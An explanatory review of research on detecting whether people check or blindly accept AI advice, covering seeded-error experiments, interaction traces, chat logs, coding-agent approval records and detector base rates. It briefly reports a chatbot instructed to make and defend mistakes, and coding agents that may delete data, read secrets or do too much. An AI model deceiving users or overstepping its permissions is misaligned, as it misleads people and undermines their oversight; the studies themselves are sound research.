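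A later trial avoided some of these problems. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly varied whether teams of child protection workers in another county could see a similar score, across 4,681 cases. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. Hospitals record these admissions whether or not anyone investigates the family, so selective labels are not a problem. Because access was assigned at random, the difference also shows that the score influenced what the teams did.

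The trial did not vary the quality of the scores, so it cannot show whether the teams would have noticed a fault in them. But the teams did not simply follow the tool. They investigated no more families overall, and no more of the children with high scores, than teams without it. Grimon and Mills found signs in the notes from the teams' case discussions that teams with the tool paid more attention to information the score did not include, such as family structure and recent changes in the family's circumstances.

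## Which actions during a task separate checking from copying?

The hotline workers received faulty advice by accident, and the county's records covered only the scores and the decisions. Researchers can instead plant errors in the advice and record what people do before they answer. Each recorded action, such as a click, pause, edit, paste or search, is called a trace. If people who catch the planted errors leave different traces from people who miss them, an organisation could look for the same traces in ordinary logs, where nobody knows in advance which advice is wrong.

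### A study with seeded errors

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recruited 77 people from two universities to work with a chatbot built on GPT-4. The researchers had instructed it to make particular mistakes and defend them if anyone objected. Participants had 15 minutes for each piece of work:

- In the quiz, they ranked 15 items by their importance for surviving on the moon or in a desert, once with the chatbot and once without. The chatbot's moon ranking put a box of matches third, although experts rank matches last because they will not burn there.
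- In the article task, they summarised a 700-word article about sneezing. The researchers seeded 11 errors, such as saying that a sneeze flushes out cells when the article said particulates.
- In the trip task, they planned a visit to Copenhagen and could look things up online. The 20 seeded errors included wrong admission prices and attractions that are not in the city.

Each person received one score per task. For the article and the trip, the score was the share of seeded errors left in the final answer. For the quiz, it was how much worse the person's ranking was with the chatbot than without it. Liu and colleagues call a high score overreliance.

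Seeded errors are useful because the researchers know exactly where the advice is wrong. But a low score does not always mean that someone checked. A participant who writes the summary without looking at the chatbot's version will include none of its errors, and one who rejects everything the chatbot suggests will score equally low. The tasks did not measure how often people accepted good advice that contradicted their own view, so the scores cannot show whether people could tell good advice from bad. The quiz score also depends on how accurate people would have been without the chatbot. Suppose two people copy its ranking in full, which leaves each item six places out on average. If one would have been three places out alone and the other five, their scores are 3 and 1, although they used the advice in the same way.

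### From browser events to five patterns

A browser extension recorded mouse movements, clicks, scrolling, typing, deleting, highlighting, copying, pasting and any pause longer than three seconds. After removing incomplete logs, the researchers had 62 for the quiz, 70 for the article and 60 for the trip.

Liu and colleagues cut each log into windows of 10 to 60 seconds, with a new window starting every second. They trained one neural network to compress the sequence of events in each window into 64 numbers, and a second to reconstruct the sequence from those numbers. Windows with similar behaviour should have similar numbers, so a clustering program could group them. This produced 154 clusters, and they kept the 54 whose average score was similar in the training and test data. In 18 of these, the scores were clearly higher or lower than in the rest of the data.

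The researchers then read the 20 most typical sequences from each cluster and described five patterns. (Where the table gives two counts, the paper's text and its summary table differ.)

| Pattern | Task | High scorers | Low scorers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasting | Trip | Pasted 5–6 times a minute, often whole paragraphs | Pasted 1–3 times a minute and sometimes edited the result | 36 or 32 |
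| Reading the task first | Article, trip | Pattern absent | Scrolled through the task page, with pauses, about 16–17 seconds after starting | 22 (article), 11 or 13 (trip) |
| Returning to the chatbot | Quiz | Switched pages 3–4 times in ten seconds, placing one item each time | Read the answer, then placed a series of items without going back | 24 or 25 |
| Moving around the page | Article | Scrolled quickly to a prominent place and copied or pasted a long passage | Moved to a precise spot, then typed and deleted | 36 or 34 |
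| Hesitating | Quiz | Paused on the task page, then typed and reworded a question to the chatbot | Pattern absent | 9 |

In the quiz, the high scorers were the ones who kept going back to the advice, and their speed suggests they were copying it rather than double-checking it. Three or four switches in ten seconds leave about three seconds for each item, which is enough to copy a list one line at a time but hardly enough to consider whether each line is right. Someone who returned just as often but spent a minute on each visit might be checking the advice instead. Only seven people showed the high-scoring pattern of frequent, quick returns.

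The hesitant participants are harder to classify. Some asked the chatbot good questions, such as "But there is no air on the moon?", and accepted its ranking anyway. Liu and colleagues suggest that they sensed a problem but failed to check other sources. However, the quiz was meant to test common sense without outside information, so they could consult only their own knowledge and the chatbot, which had been instructed to defend its mistakes. Their behaviour looks more like a failed check than copying. A seeded error in someone's final answer is therefore weaker evidence of blind acceptance than it first appears.

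### How much do the five patterns prove?

The main weakness is that every window is given the person's score for the whole task. Suppose someone spends five minutes carefully looking up museum prices and then pastes in the rest of the itinerary unread. If many errors remain, those five minutes also count as high-scoring behaviour. This could create misleading patterns and also hide real ones among the 36 clusters that showed no difference.

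The windows also overlap heavily. A 15-minute task contains 841 windows of 60 seconds, and each shares 59 seconds with the next. Sixty people therefore supply about 50,000 windows but only 60 scores. The paper describes its statistical tests as comparing the scores of sequences, which suggests that each window counted as a separate observation. If so, a few people with unusual habits could make a cluster look significant. With independent data, chance would produce about three significant clusters out of 54 on average, but here it could produce many more.

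If windows from one person appear in both the training and test data, so does that person's score, and a cluster can pass the similarity test without providing any evidence about new people. Liu and colleagues left out one participant at a time when they validated the neural network, but they do not state how they divided the windows for clustering. Small clusters also pass this test easily, because it keeps any cluster in which the two sets show no statistically significant difference.

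People who paste more of the chatbot's text will tend to have higher scores even if they read as carefully as everyone else, because pasting puts the chatbot's errors into the answer. Reading the task first is more informative because it happens before any advice arrives and cannot carry an error into the answer. None of the five patterns involves looking something up, although this would have been the most direct way to check the trip advice.

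The psychological explanations are the researchers' interpretations. For example, they describe frequent pasting as fast, intuitive thinking, and support this with two-sentence accounts participants wrote after each task. But the researchers coded these accounts using categories based partly on the patterns they had already found. They also acknowledge that time pressure, low motivation or inexperience could produce the same behaviour, and that they have too little data to build a predictive model. The patterns are best treated as hypotheses for a larger study.

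### Does editing show that someone checked?

Editing seems like a good sign because it requires at least some contact with the text. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026), in *PaperTrail*, use it to measure reliance when people revise an AI draft:

reliance = 1 − (words added, deleted or replaced) / (words in the longer text).

The count ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same word. A score of 1 means the person made no substantive changes.

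In one experiment, 26 NASA researchers edited drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, using two interfaces. One linked the chatbot's answers to passages in the source papers. The other, PaperTrail, also split the answers into separate claims and marked those without support. Participants trusted the language model less with PaperTrail (an average of 3.68 against 4.22 on a seven-point scale), but relied on it about as much (0.75 against 0.73). More than half said that lack of time had limited what they could do.

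The researchers did not compare the measure with whether the edits were correct, and a score may not show whether someone caught the errors. Suppose the measure counts 150 words in a draft. Someone who checks every claim and corrects the single wrong word scores 0.993, which looks like almost complete reliance. Someone who rewords 60 words for style and leaves the wrong one in place scores 0.6. One participant made no edits but had asked the chatbot questions to verify its answers. The sample may also be missing some of the least careful people. The researchers excluded 12 others who finished the study, some because they had spent under ten minutes on each task without using the interface's features, much as a blind follower would.

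Edit distance starts from a draft that the person certainly had. When people write their own text after seeing a suggestion, the text can also resemble the suggestion by coincidence. Welzel and Vincent (2026) measured this coincidental similarity in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*. They had 47 people answer two questions about a short story, one with an AI suggestion and one without, and compared every answer with the suggestion for that question, whether or not the writer had seen it.

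Of all the distinct words in an answer and the suggestion combined, 10.8% appeared in both when people had seen the suggestion and 9.3% when they had not, so about 86% of the overlap arose without any influence. Scores for similarity of meaning were 0.676 and 0.642 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. Comparing people's answers with a suggestion they never saw serves the same purpose as hiding recommendations from some physicians.

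### Following one statement through a document

In *TraceMind*, Mei, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested whether people took in the AI's advice at all, which is a narrower question than whether they checked it. Sixty-two participants each wrote a long announcement or post with a chatbot's help. A program then split each finished text into individual statements, such as the time of a meeting, and gave the participant up to 20 multiple-choice questions about them, each with four options. Participants answered 74% of 1,187 questions correctly. If they guessed at random whenever they did not know the answer, they had taken in only about 66% of the statements in their own documents.

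The researchers' model, also called TraceMind, is designed to predict these answers from mouse and keyboard activity. It finds each statement wherever it appeared in the chat and in successive drafts, and tracks its position on the screen over time. It then combines mouse movements near the statement, the timing of actions, and 40 features such as whether the person went back to the statement after editing. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Mei and colleagues state that they tested the model only on people whose data they had not used to train it.

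Given one statement that its author recognised and one that its author did not, TraceMind rated the recognised one higher 81% of the time. A model using totals such as time on screen and numbers of clicks, pastes and edits did so 62% of the time, slightly worse than a model using only the statement's wording and context, which scored 65%. TraceMind's score fell to 73% when the researchers stopped it from tracing statements back through the chat and earlier drafts. What people did with a particular statement was evidently far more informative than how active they were overall.

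Some individual traces had smaller effects than one might expect:

| What happened to the statement | Author recognised it |
|---|---|
| Copied from the chatbot word for word | 73.7% |
| Taken from the chatbot with rewording | 74.5% |
| Not edited after entering the draft | 67.7% |
| Edited once | 76.3% |
| Edited repeatedly | 79.4% |

(The last three rows cover only statements that came from the chatbot.)

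Pasting the chatbot's exact words made almost no difference to whether people recognised a statement, but they recognised statements more often if they had edited them afterwards. They still recognised two-thirds of the statements they never edited, so a lack of edits is poor evidence that someone did not read the text. Editing may not have caused the higher recognition, because people probably edit the details that already matter to them.

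Traces were also somewhat informative when authors misjudged their own knowledge. Authors said they were confident in a third of their wrong answers. They had returned to these statements in the draft 43% of the time, compared with 57% for statements they recognised with equal confidence. They had also checked the chatbot's text less often before revising, an average of 0.57 times compared with 0.99.

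Returning to the text was therefore a good sign here and a bad one in the survival quiz. Mei and colleagues' participants went back to statements in documents they were developing, while the quiz-takers seem to have been fetching the next item to copy. The two studies also used different criteria. Recognition is needed for checking a statement but does not show that anyone checked it. Someone who copies a wrong price into an itinerary and looks at it three times will probably recognise it later, even if they never noticed the error. Mei and colleagues did not seed errors, so TraceMind's accuracy at predicting whether people catch mistakes is unknown.

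### Time taken and sources opened

A user may accept an answer too quickly to have read it. Reading a 300-word answer at 240 words a minute takes 75 seconds, so someone who accepts it after five seconds has not read it all. They may still have had a good reason to accept it, such as the advisor's track record or an answer they had already worked out.

Slow acceptance is harder to interpret. In *Raising the Stakes*, people with more at stake took longer to decide but tended to give up more of their right answers for wrong advice. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants responded much more slowly after the most forcefully persuasive explanations. Timing began only after the whole explanation had appeared, so display time does not account for the delay. Reliance differed between the kinds of explanation, but overall accuracy did not. An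 analyst who treated a long pause as a sign of careful checking could therefore mistake the effect of persuasive language for checking.

Opening a source is a more specific sign of checking, because it shows the person evidence outside the advice. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording source clicks and follow-up questions, and suggest that heavy reliance with little verification may reveal a problem that the usual measures miss. But *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) found that on every chatbot tested, people hovered over or clicked on references less than 25% of the time. ChatGPT had the highest rates, about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Users were mostly satisfied, even with systems whose references were less accurate.

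If most people rarely click, we can learn little about any one of them from the lack of a click. How often people click also depends heavily on the task. In Warren and colleagues' fact-checking experiment, for example, most participants opened every document.

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) points out that people might treat a link as a sign of credibility and accept the answer without opening the link, which would be spurious acceptance. However, according to Martin-Boyle and colleagues' summary of that paper, its experiment found that sources reduced reliance on wrong answers. In Martin-Boyle and colleagues' own study, clicks on the source features had almost no correlation with how much people edited (0.02 with one interface and −0.11 with the other). They note that extra clicks could reflect careful checking, confusion or a clumsy interface.

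### Programming assistants

Programmers using AI tools leave unusually rich traces, but they rarely face a single recommendation to accept or reject. Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, therefore measure how much work the tool saved. They recorded the keystrokes, clicks and screens of 40 freelance developers building web applications, and software divided each recording into steps. A language model then estimated how many steps an average person would have needed without AI. If the recording has n steps and the version without AI has m, the score is

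offloading score = (m − n) / m.

A developer who took 150 steps for work that would otherwise take 250 scores 0.4, the fraction of steps saved. Human judges found over 85% of a sample of the estimated steps plausible.

Half the developers had one hour and half had four. Earlier research suggests people rely more on tools under time pressure, so the researchers used the time limit to test their measure. The average offloading score was 0.451 with one hour and 0.308 with four, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The share of the finished code that came from AI was 15.2% with one hour and 5.2% with four, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. With 20 people in each group, this is weak evidence that offloading is a better measure than the share of AI code. Handing over more work may also be sensible when time is short.

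Padmakumar and colleagues also asked each developer ten questions about how their own application worked. Across all 40 developers, the correlation between offloading and understanding was only −0.145, so offloading accounted for about 2% of the variation in understanding. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers excluded 11 developers who had offloaded a good deal and still understood their code well, but excluding people who don't fit a pattern always makes it look stronger. Five of those 11 reported using AI for features they did not know how to build. One described planning back and forth with the model to avoid being limited to a single line of thinking. Treating every high offloading score as blind acceptance would therefore misjudge these developers.

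### Reading a trace

Each of these traces could come from someone with or without good reasons, and an analyst usually needs one more record to tell which. People's messages to a chatbot, which the table leaves out, can supply some of the missing evidence.

| Trace | Grounded reading | Blind reading | Extra record that would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pastes a long passage unchanged | Read it in the chat and found it sound | Did not read it | Later visits to individual statements, and whether a seeded error survives |
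| Edits heavily | Corrects faults | Changes the style and leaves the facts unchecked | Which statements changed, and whether they were wrong |
| Keeps returning to the advice | Compares it with other evidence | Copies it one item at a time | Time spent on each visit, and what the person looked at in between |
| Accepts within seconds | Knows that the advisor has a good record on such cases | Accepts whatever appears | Whether acceptance falls after news that the record has worsened |
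| Accepts after a long pause | Weighs the evidence | Is distracted, or is reading a long and persuasive text | Activity during the pause, and whether acceptance falls when the advice is faulty |
| Opens a source | Tests the claim against it | Glances at it and takes its existence as proof | Whether the person rejects claims that the source contradicts |
| Opens no source | Already knows the subject | Takes the link itself as proof | A test of knowledge beforehand, and the response to a seeded false citation |
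| Leaves most of the work to the tool | Tests the result and learns from it | Submits whatever works at first sight | Tests run before submission, and questions about the work afterwards |

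## What can conversations and approval records from everyday use show?

Chat logs often reveal more than clicks because they contain users' requests, follow-up questions and sometimes challenges or corrections. If someone writes "that can't be right, the invoice is from March", we can see that they checked the answer against the invoice date. But the log usually ends when the person stops typing, so it does not record whether they then looked up the facts, ran the code, asked a colleague or discarded the answer.

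A user who never challenged an answer may still have checked it. How strongly their silence suggests that they didn't depends on how often users who check say so in the chat. Suppose half of all users check an answer, and a fifth of those mention it to the chatbot. Out of 100 users, 40 check silently and 50 do not check, so 44% of the silent users have checked, only slightly less than the 50% of all users. If four-fifths of the users who checked mentioned it, the share would be 17%, and silence would be fairly good evidence that a user had not checked.

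### Students using ChatGPT in a quiz

Zheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Do Students Rely on AI?*, analysed 315 conversations between 182 university students and ChatGPT-4 in autumn 2023, when few students knew the tool well. For half an hour of their usual study sessions, the chatbot replaced the peers who normally helped them. Each conversation covers one student's work on one quiz question.

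The students gave no first answer before asking for help. The researchers, who argue that learners often have none to give, instead classified each conversation by whether ChatGPT's replies were correct, whether they addressed the student's question, whether the student followed them, and whether the final answer was right. Wrong replies count as irrelevant, which leaves 12 combinations. For example, "appropriate reliance" means following correct, relevant advice to a right answer, and "inappropriate self-reliance" means ignoring such advice and getting the question wrong.

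Teaching assistants graded the answers, and GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, supplied the other three labels. It agreed with human labels more than 85% of the time, in a test on fewer than 30 conversations. Students followed the advice in about 52% of all conversations. The study's counts also show how this varied with the quality of the advice:

| ChatGPT's advice | Conversations | Students followed it | Right answer when followed | Right answer when not followed |
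|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and relevant | 212 | 62% | 50% | 43% |
| Correct but irrelevant | 47 | 4% | 1 of 2 | 13% |
| Wrong | 56 | 54% | 57% | 35% |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the students did not rely on ChatGPT too much, partly because students failed to follow good advice 46 times but followed wrong advice to a wrong answer only 13 times. But ChatGPT gave good advice almost four times as often as wrong advice, so students had far more chances to make the first kind of mistake. Relative to those chances, the two mistakes were about equally common, at 22% and 23%. Students followed wrong advice only 8 percentage points less often than good advice, a gap that could be due to chance. They may have relied on ChatGPT only moderately, but they showed little sign of distinguishing good advice from wrong advice.

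Oddly, students who followed wrong advice got the right answer slightly more often than those who followed good advice. This may be due to the small numbers or to how the conversations were labeled. GPT-4o was instructed to mark a conversation as wrong if any reply contained an error, so ChatGPT may also have given the right answer in some of those conversations.

The label for following advice is even less certain. In one published example, a student asked for the formula relating heat to entropy and received the right one, heat divided by temperature. The student then divided by 20 instead of 293, apparently forgetting to convert from Celsius to kelvin. The study classifies this as following good advice unsuccessfully, but in its explanation it states that the student did not follow the advice. A student who already knew the formula could also count as following the advice, even though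 the agreement would be coincidental.

The researchers then trained several programs to predict whether a student would follow the advice. The best were right in 78% of test conversations, compared with 52% for always guessing "followed". The strongest predictors were how closely the student's messages resembled the quiz question, how long the student spent, and how complex the language was. These features may help predict whether students follow advice, but they don't show why.

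Nearly half the students used ChatGPT for only one question. Some may have found an error and lost confidence in the chatbot, while others may have needed no more help or tired of the slow internet connection. A student who spots a mistake can leave without disputing it, so a conversation without a challenge may have ended because the student checked the answer and found it wrong.

### Nine patterns of asking and using

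Recording what students do with the answers fills part of this gap. In *RelianceScope*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 1,362 chat messages and 2,708 code edits from 79 students in a university web programming course, who had 20 minutes to build a to-do list application with a chatbot's help. The researchers divided the logs into 427 segments, each about one piece of knowledge. For each segment, they classified how the student asked for help and how the student used the answer, with three levels for each. The table shows typical behaviour for the nine resulting patterns.

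| | Passive use: takes the answer as given | Active use: analyses the answer | Constructive use: adapts or builds on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive asking:** leaves the kind of help to the chatbot | Pastes in the instructions, then pastes out the code | Requests the full code, then customises it | Requests the full code, then writes their own version |
| **Active asking:** names the specific problem | Asks what a command does, reads the answer and moves on | Asks about an error, then corrects it | Asks about an error, then experiments with the code |
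| **Constructive asking:** chooses the form of help | Asks for an example and pastes it | Asks for an example, then asks what part of it means | Asks for a hint and writes the code alone |

The most reliant pattern, passive asking with passive use, made up 44% of segments. In 46%, the student asked at one level and used the answer at another. For example, one student kept submitting the task instructions to the chatbot but then wrote the code independently. This student would look much more dependent from the messages alone than from the code edits. More active asking tended to go with more active use, but only weakly (0.092 on a scale from −1 to 1).

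"Passive" describes segments with no visible sign of greater effort, because the more active level takes precedence when a segment shows signs of several. A student whose use is coded as passive may still have checked the answer. The coding rules count reading an answer and moving on as passive, and a student might do the same after comparing the answer with what they knew and finding it correct.

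Students behaved much the same whether or not a pretest showed they knew the material. Jin and colleagues find this worrying, because students could have saved their effort for what they had yet to learn. But a student who already knows how to write the code may be able to judge the chatbot's version at a glance. Pasting it would then be a reasonable way to rely on advice, even if it is a poor way to practise.

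Even these logs did not record what students did elsewhere. The researchers excluded 11 chat logs because the students had pasted in code from an outside source, presumably another chatbot.

### What do the F1 scores mean?

Classifying every segment by hand is slow, so Jin and colleagues tested language models on 150 of them. They scored the models with F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of segments labelled passive that human coders also considered passive, and recall is the share of all passive segments that the model found:

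F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The best scores were 0.807 for passive asking and 0.760 for passive use, both from versions of Google's Gemini 3. If precision and recall were equal, a model scoring 0.760 would find 76 of every 100 passive segments, and 24 of every 100 segments it labelled passive would be something else. But a precision of 65% and a recall of 91.5% would give the same score, with many more segments wrongly labelled passive. A teacher would need both figures to know how many students the model would misjudge.

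F1 also depends on how common passive behaviour is. If 60% of segments were passive, a program that labelled every segment passive would have an F1 of 0.75.

A more informative measure is how often the models chose the right level out of three. The best did so for 72% of segments when judging how students asked and 63% when judging how they used the answer. The human coders agreed with one another 84% and 72% of the time, so the models were about 8 to 12 points behind. Jin and colleagues describe the models' F1 scores as comparable to human agreement, but F1 and agreement are different measures. Newer models may close this gap, but they would still learn to reproduce the coders' categories, in which checking an answer without mentioning it can count as passive use.

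### Large studies of conversations with Claude

AI companies can classify far more conversations than any course can supply. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could distort users' beliefs, replace their moral judgments, or lead them to hand over decisions that depend on their values.

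One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and a second rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each kind of potential. In validation tests, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This standard is lenient because a model that rated everything "mild" would miss it only when the human's rating was "severe".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%), more than any other kind of severe potential. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software development. Users who relied on Claude for moral judgments usually asked for a verdict and rarely pushed back. Others asked Claude to write personal messages and accepted the drafts with replies such as "perfect" or "I'll send this".

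These replies are better evidence of acceptance than silence, but a user might still reread the message and decide not to send it. Sharma and colleagues therefore mostly measured the potential for harm. They also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user returning to say they regretted sending a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions against the user's values in 0.018%.

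The researchers think these figures are probably too low, because many people who regret following advice never return to tell the chatbot. When a user doesn't return, we can't tell from the log whether they later regretted the advice or checked it. But classification errors could also make the figures too high, since wrongly flagging one conversation in 2,000 would be enough to produce the entire 0.048%.

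Users who ask questions in the chat aren't always challenging the AI either. In some conversations about imagined persecution, users repeatedly asked "am I crazy?" and treated Claude's reassurance as proof. Good ratings also don't show that a user had good reasons. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of positive ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs.

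Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) looked for scrutiny directly. Claude Sonnet 4 classified 9,830 conversations from one week in January 2026, each with several exchanges, for the presence or absence of 11 behaviours. In the 12.3% of conversations where Claude produced something such as a document or a program, users gave more detailed instructions but were less likely to scrutinise the result:

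| Behaviour | Difference when Claude produced a document, program or similar output |
|---|---|
| Pointing out missing context | −5.2 percentage points |
| Checking facts | −3.7 percentage points |
| Questioning Claude's reasoning | −3.1 percentage points |

Anthropic suggests that users may ask fewer questions about a result because it looks polished, which would be a form of spurious acceptance. It adds that facts may matter less in some of these tasks, and that users may test the result outside the chat. Running a program is usually a better check than asking Claude whether it works. Users who challenge Claude less in the chat could therefore be checking less or checking more effectively.

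In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work*, an AI interviewer asked 129 people about their recent work with Claude, and 51% described checking it against something outside the conversation. They used source documents, their own data, tests, other people or a second AI system. The participants had volunteered after registering for a course on using AI, and most who answered a follow-up survey used AI daily, so the 51% is a poor estimate for users in general. But for people like these, a chat that shows no checking is weak evidence that they didn't check, because their usual checks may never appear there.

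The interviews also suggest that users are less likely to check AI advice when they lack expertise in the subject, which participants named as the biggest barrier to checking, ahead of time pressure. An expert's silence may therefore need to be interpreted differently from a beginner's, but a chat log often gives only hints about which one the user is.

### Approving a coding agent's actions

A coding agent can write programs, run commands and change files for its user. It may ask permission before each action, and the user can approve the action, refuse it or turn on automatic approval. The log records these choices, but a user might turn on automatic approval because they have good reason to trust the agent or because they aren't paying attention.

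Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people used its coding agent, Claude Code, which by default asked users to approve every action. New users turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that they had moved from approving each step to monitoring the work and intervening when necessary.

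That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Someone who approves every step can refuse a bad action before it starts, so they have less need to interrupt. Interruptions might rise with automatic approval even if users paid no more attention. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the beginning.

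Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to the more favourable reading. Across about 400,000 sessions, the agent took around 12 actions per instruction from experts and five from novices. Users with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success, such as passing tests, in 28–33% of sessions, compared with 15% for novices. But a model judged expertise from the transcript, partly by what users asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. An expert who checked the work silently might be rated lower, so the study cannot show how well silent checking works.

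Developers can also review some parts of the work more carefully than others. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review. A quick approval may therefore come from someone who plans to inspect the result later. Permission records capture only part of how developers oversee agents. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes four forms of oversight found in earlier interviews with developers: setting controls in advance, planning with the agent, monitoring it as it works and reviewing the result.

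However, reviewing the code later cannot catch everything. Wu and colleagues point out that an agent can run a command that deletes data, or read a file containing secrets, without leaving any sign in the finished code. If a user has set no limits beforehand and approves such an action without reading the request, even a careful code review will come too late.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most commands are probably safe, and a careful reader would approve those too, so the high rate does not prove that users fail to read the requests. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, but they may do so simply because they prefer another approach, which makes the two rates hard to compare.

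Planting an error on purpose provides better evidence. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Testers worked in an environment built for the study and might have been more careful with their own files. Anthropic also published the result while announcing that automated checks would replace most permission requests, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, the experiment shows that people can approve many requests one by one with very little checking, and they may be paying no more attention than people who have turned the requests off.

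## How reliable would a detector of blind acceptance be, and what should it record?

A company could build a program to flag acceptances that look blind, using traces such as quick approvals, unopened sources and unedited pastes. Whether the flags are worth acting on depends on how common blind acceptance is, as well as the program's accuracy.

### Why most flags may be wrong

Suppose 10% of acceptances are blind and the detector is right 80% of the time, both about these and about the rest. Out of 100 acceptances, it flags 8 of the 10 blind ones and 18 of the other 90, so only 8 of its 26 flags (31%) are correct. In general, if a share b of acceptances is blind, and the detector flags a share s of the blind ones and a share f of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

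b · s / [b · s + (1 − b) · f].

With the same detector, 80% of flags would be correct if half of all acceptances were blind, but only 8% if one in fifty were.

COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk criminal defendants pose, is about as accurate as this imaginary detector. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) reports that 47% of its warnings about violence were right in a sample where 17.3% of defendants reoffended violently. If only 2% had reoffended violently, 8% of the warnings would be right, and courts that detained everyone COMPAS flagged would lock up 12 or 13 people for each offence they prevented.

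Acting on the flags is worthwhile if the 8 correct ones do more good than the 18 wrong ones do harm, which means a wrong flag must do less than 44% as much harm as a correct one does good. A gentle prompt, such as a request to look at the dose again, could easily meet this condition, because it takes a careful physician only a few seconds and may lead a careless one to find a mistake.

A sanction is much harder to justify. If a false accusation did five times as much harm as a correct one did good, more than 83% of flags would have to be correct for sanctions to do more good than harm. With this detector, that would require more than 55% of acceptances to be blind. Sanctions can also affect people who haven't been accused. *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, found that students often feared false accusations from software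 that detects AI-written text.

Prompts from this detector would also interrupt about a quarter of all acceptances. People may stop reading prompts that appear so often, as Anthropic's testers seemed to do with permission requests. If the flags go to a supervisor instead, a surge of them could overwhelm reviewers, a risk that *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) raises about human review of AI agents.

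An organisation might wait for several flags before acting. Suppose 10% of users accept everything blindly and the others never do. If the detector's errors are independent, 88% of the users it flags three times in a row will be blind followers, but requiring three flags in a row will miss about half of the blind followers. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) describes the same trade-off for surveillance systems in general.

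But the errors probably won't be independent. A physician who approves quickly because they know the subject well may trigger the detector every time. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) makes a similar argument about essays. Suppose 10% of honest students write so much like an AI system that any detector will flag their essays at a rate within 5 percentage points of its rate for AI-written ones. Any detector that catches 80% of AI-written essays will then flag at least 75% of these students' essays. At a university with 10,000 students, that means about 750 false accusations.

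The same detector may be more useful for estimating how common blind acceptance is in a large group. If it flags 26% of acceptances, the estimated blind share is (0.26 − 0.20) / (0.80 − 0.20), or 10%, and nobody has to judge any individual. But the estimate is sensitive to the detector's error rates. If the true share is 10% but the detector flags 25% of the acceptances that aren't blind, instead of the assumed 20%, it will flag 30.5% overall and the estimate will be 17.5%.

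### Would the detector stay accurate in ordinary use?

One reason a detector might be unreliable is that experts can accept advice quickly for good reasons. Wrong advice also seems to mislead experts less often. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automated checks did not detect. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of these defects, intermediate ones 39% and beginners 17%. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), when an AI system gave a wrong answer about a tutoring decision without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and participants recruited online 75.5%.

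The same flag can therefore be more reliable for some users than for others. If 20% of beginners' acceptances and 2% of experts' were blind, the detector in the example would be right about 50% of the beginners' acceptances it flagged and 8% of the experts'. These studies do not show that experts' quick acceptances are sound, though. In the programming study, people averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into the repair.

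A detector trained on seeded errors may also work less well on ordinary advice. *EduPanel* (2026) tested whether experts could spot errors planted in an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. In the programming tasks, people fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. People who miss an obvious error may not have read the advice, so a detector trained on obvious errors would learn to recognise only that behaviour, and not that of people who read the advice carefully but miss a subtle error.

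The number of seeded errors matters too. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. The researchers gave participants feedback and mixed ordinary images, 20% of which showed cancerous cells, with images whose answers were known. When cancerous cells appeared in 50% of the known-answer images instead of 20%, people missed fewer of them in the ordinary images but raised more false alarms. By analogy, a workplace that seeds many errors could make its staff reject more good advice as well as more bad advice.

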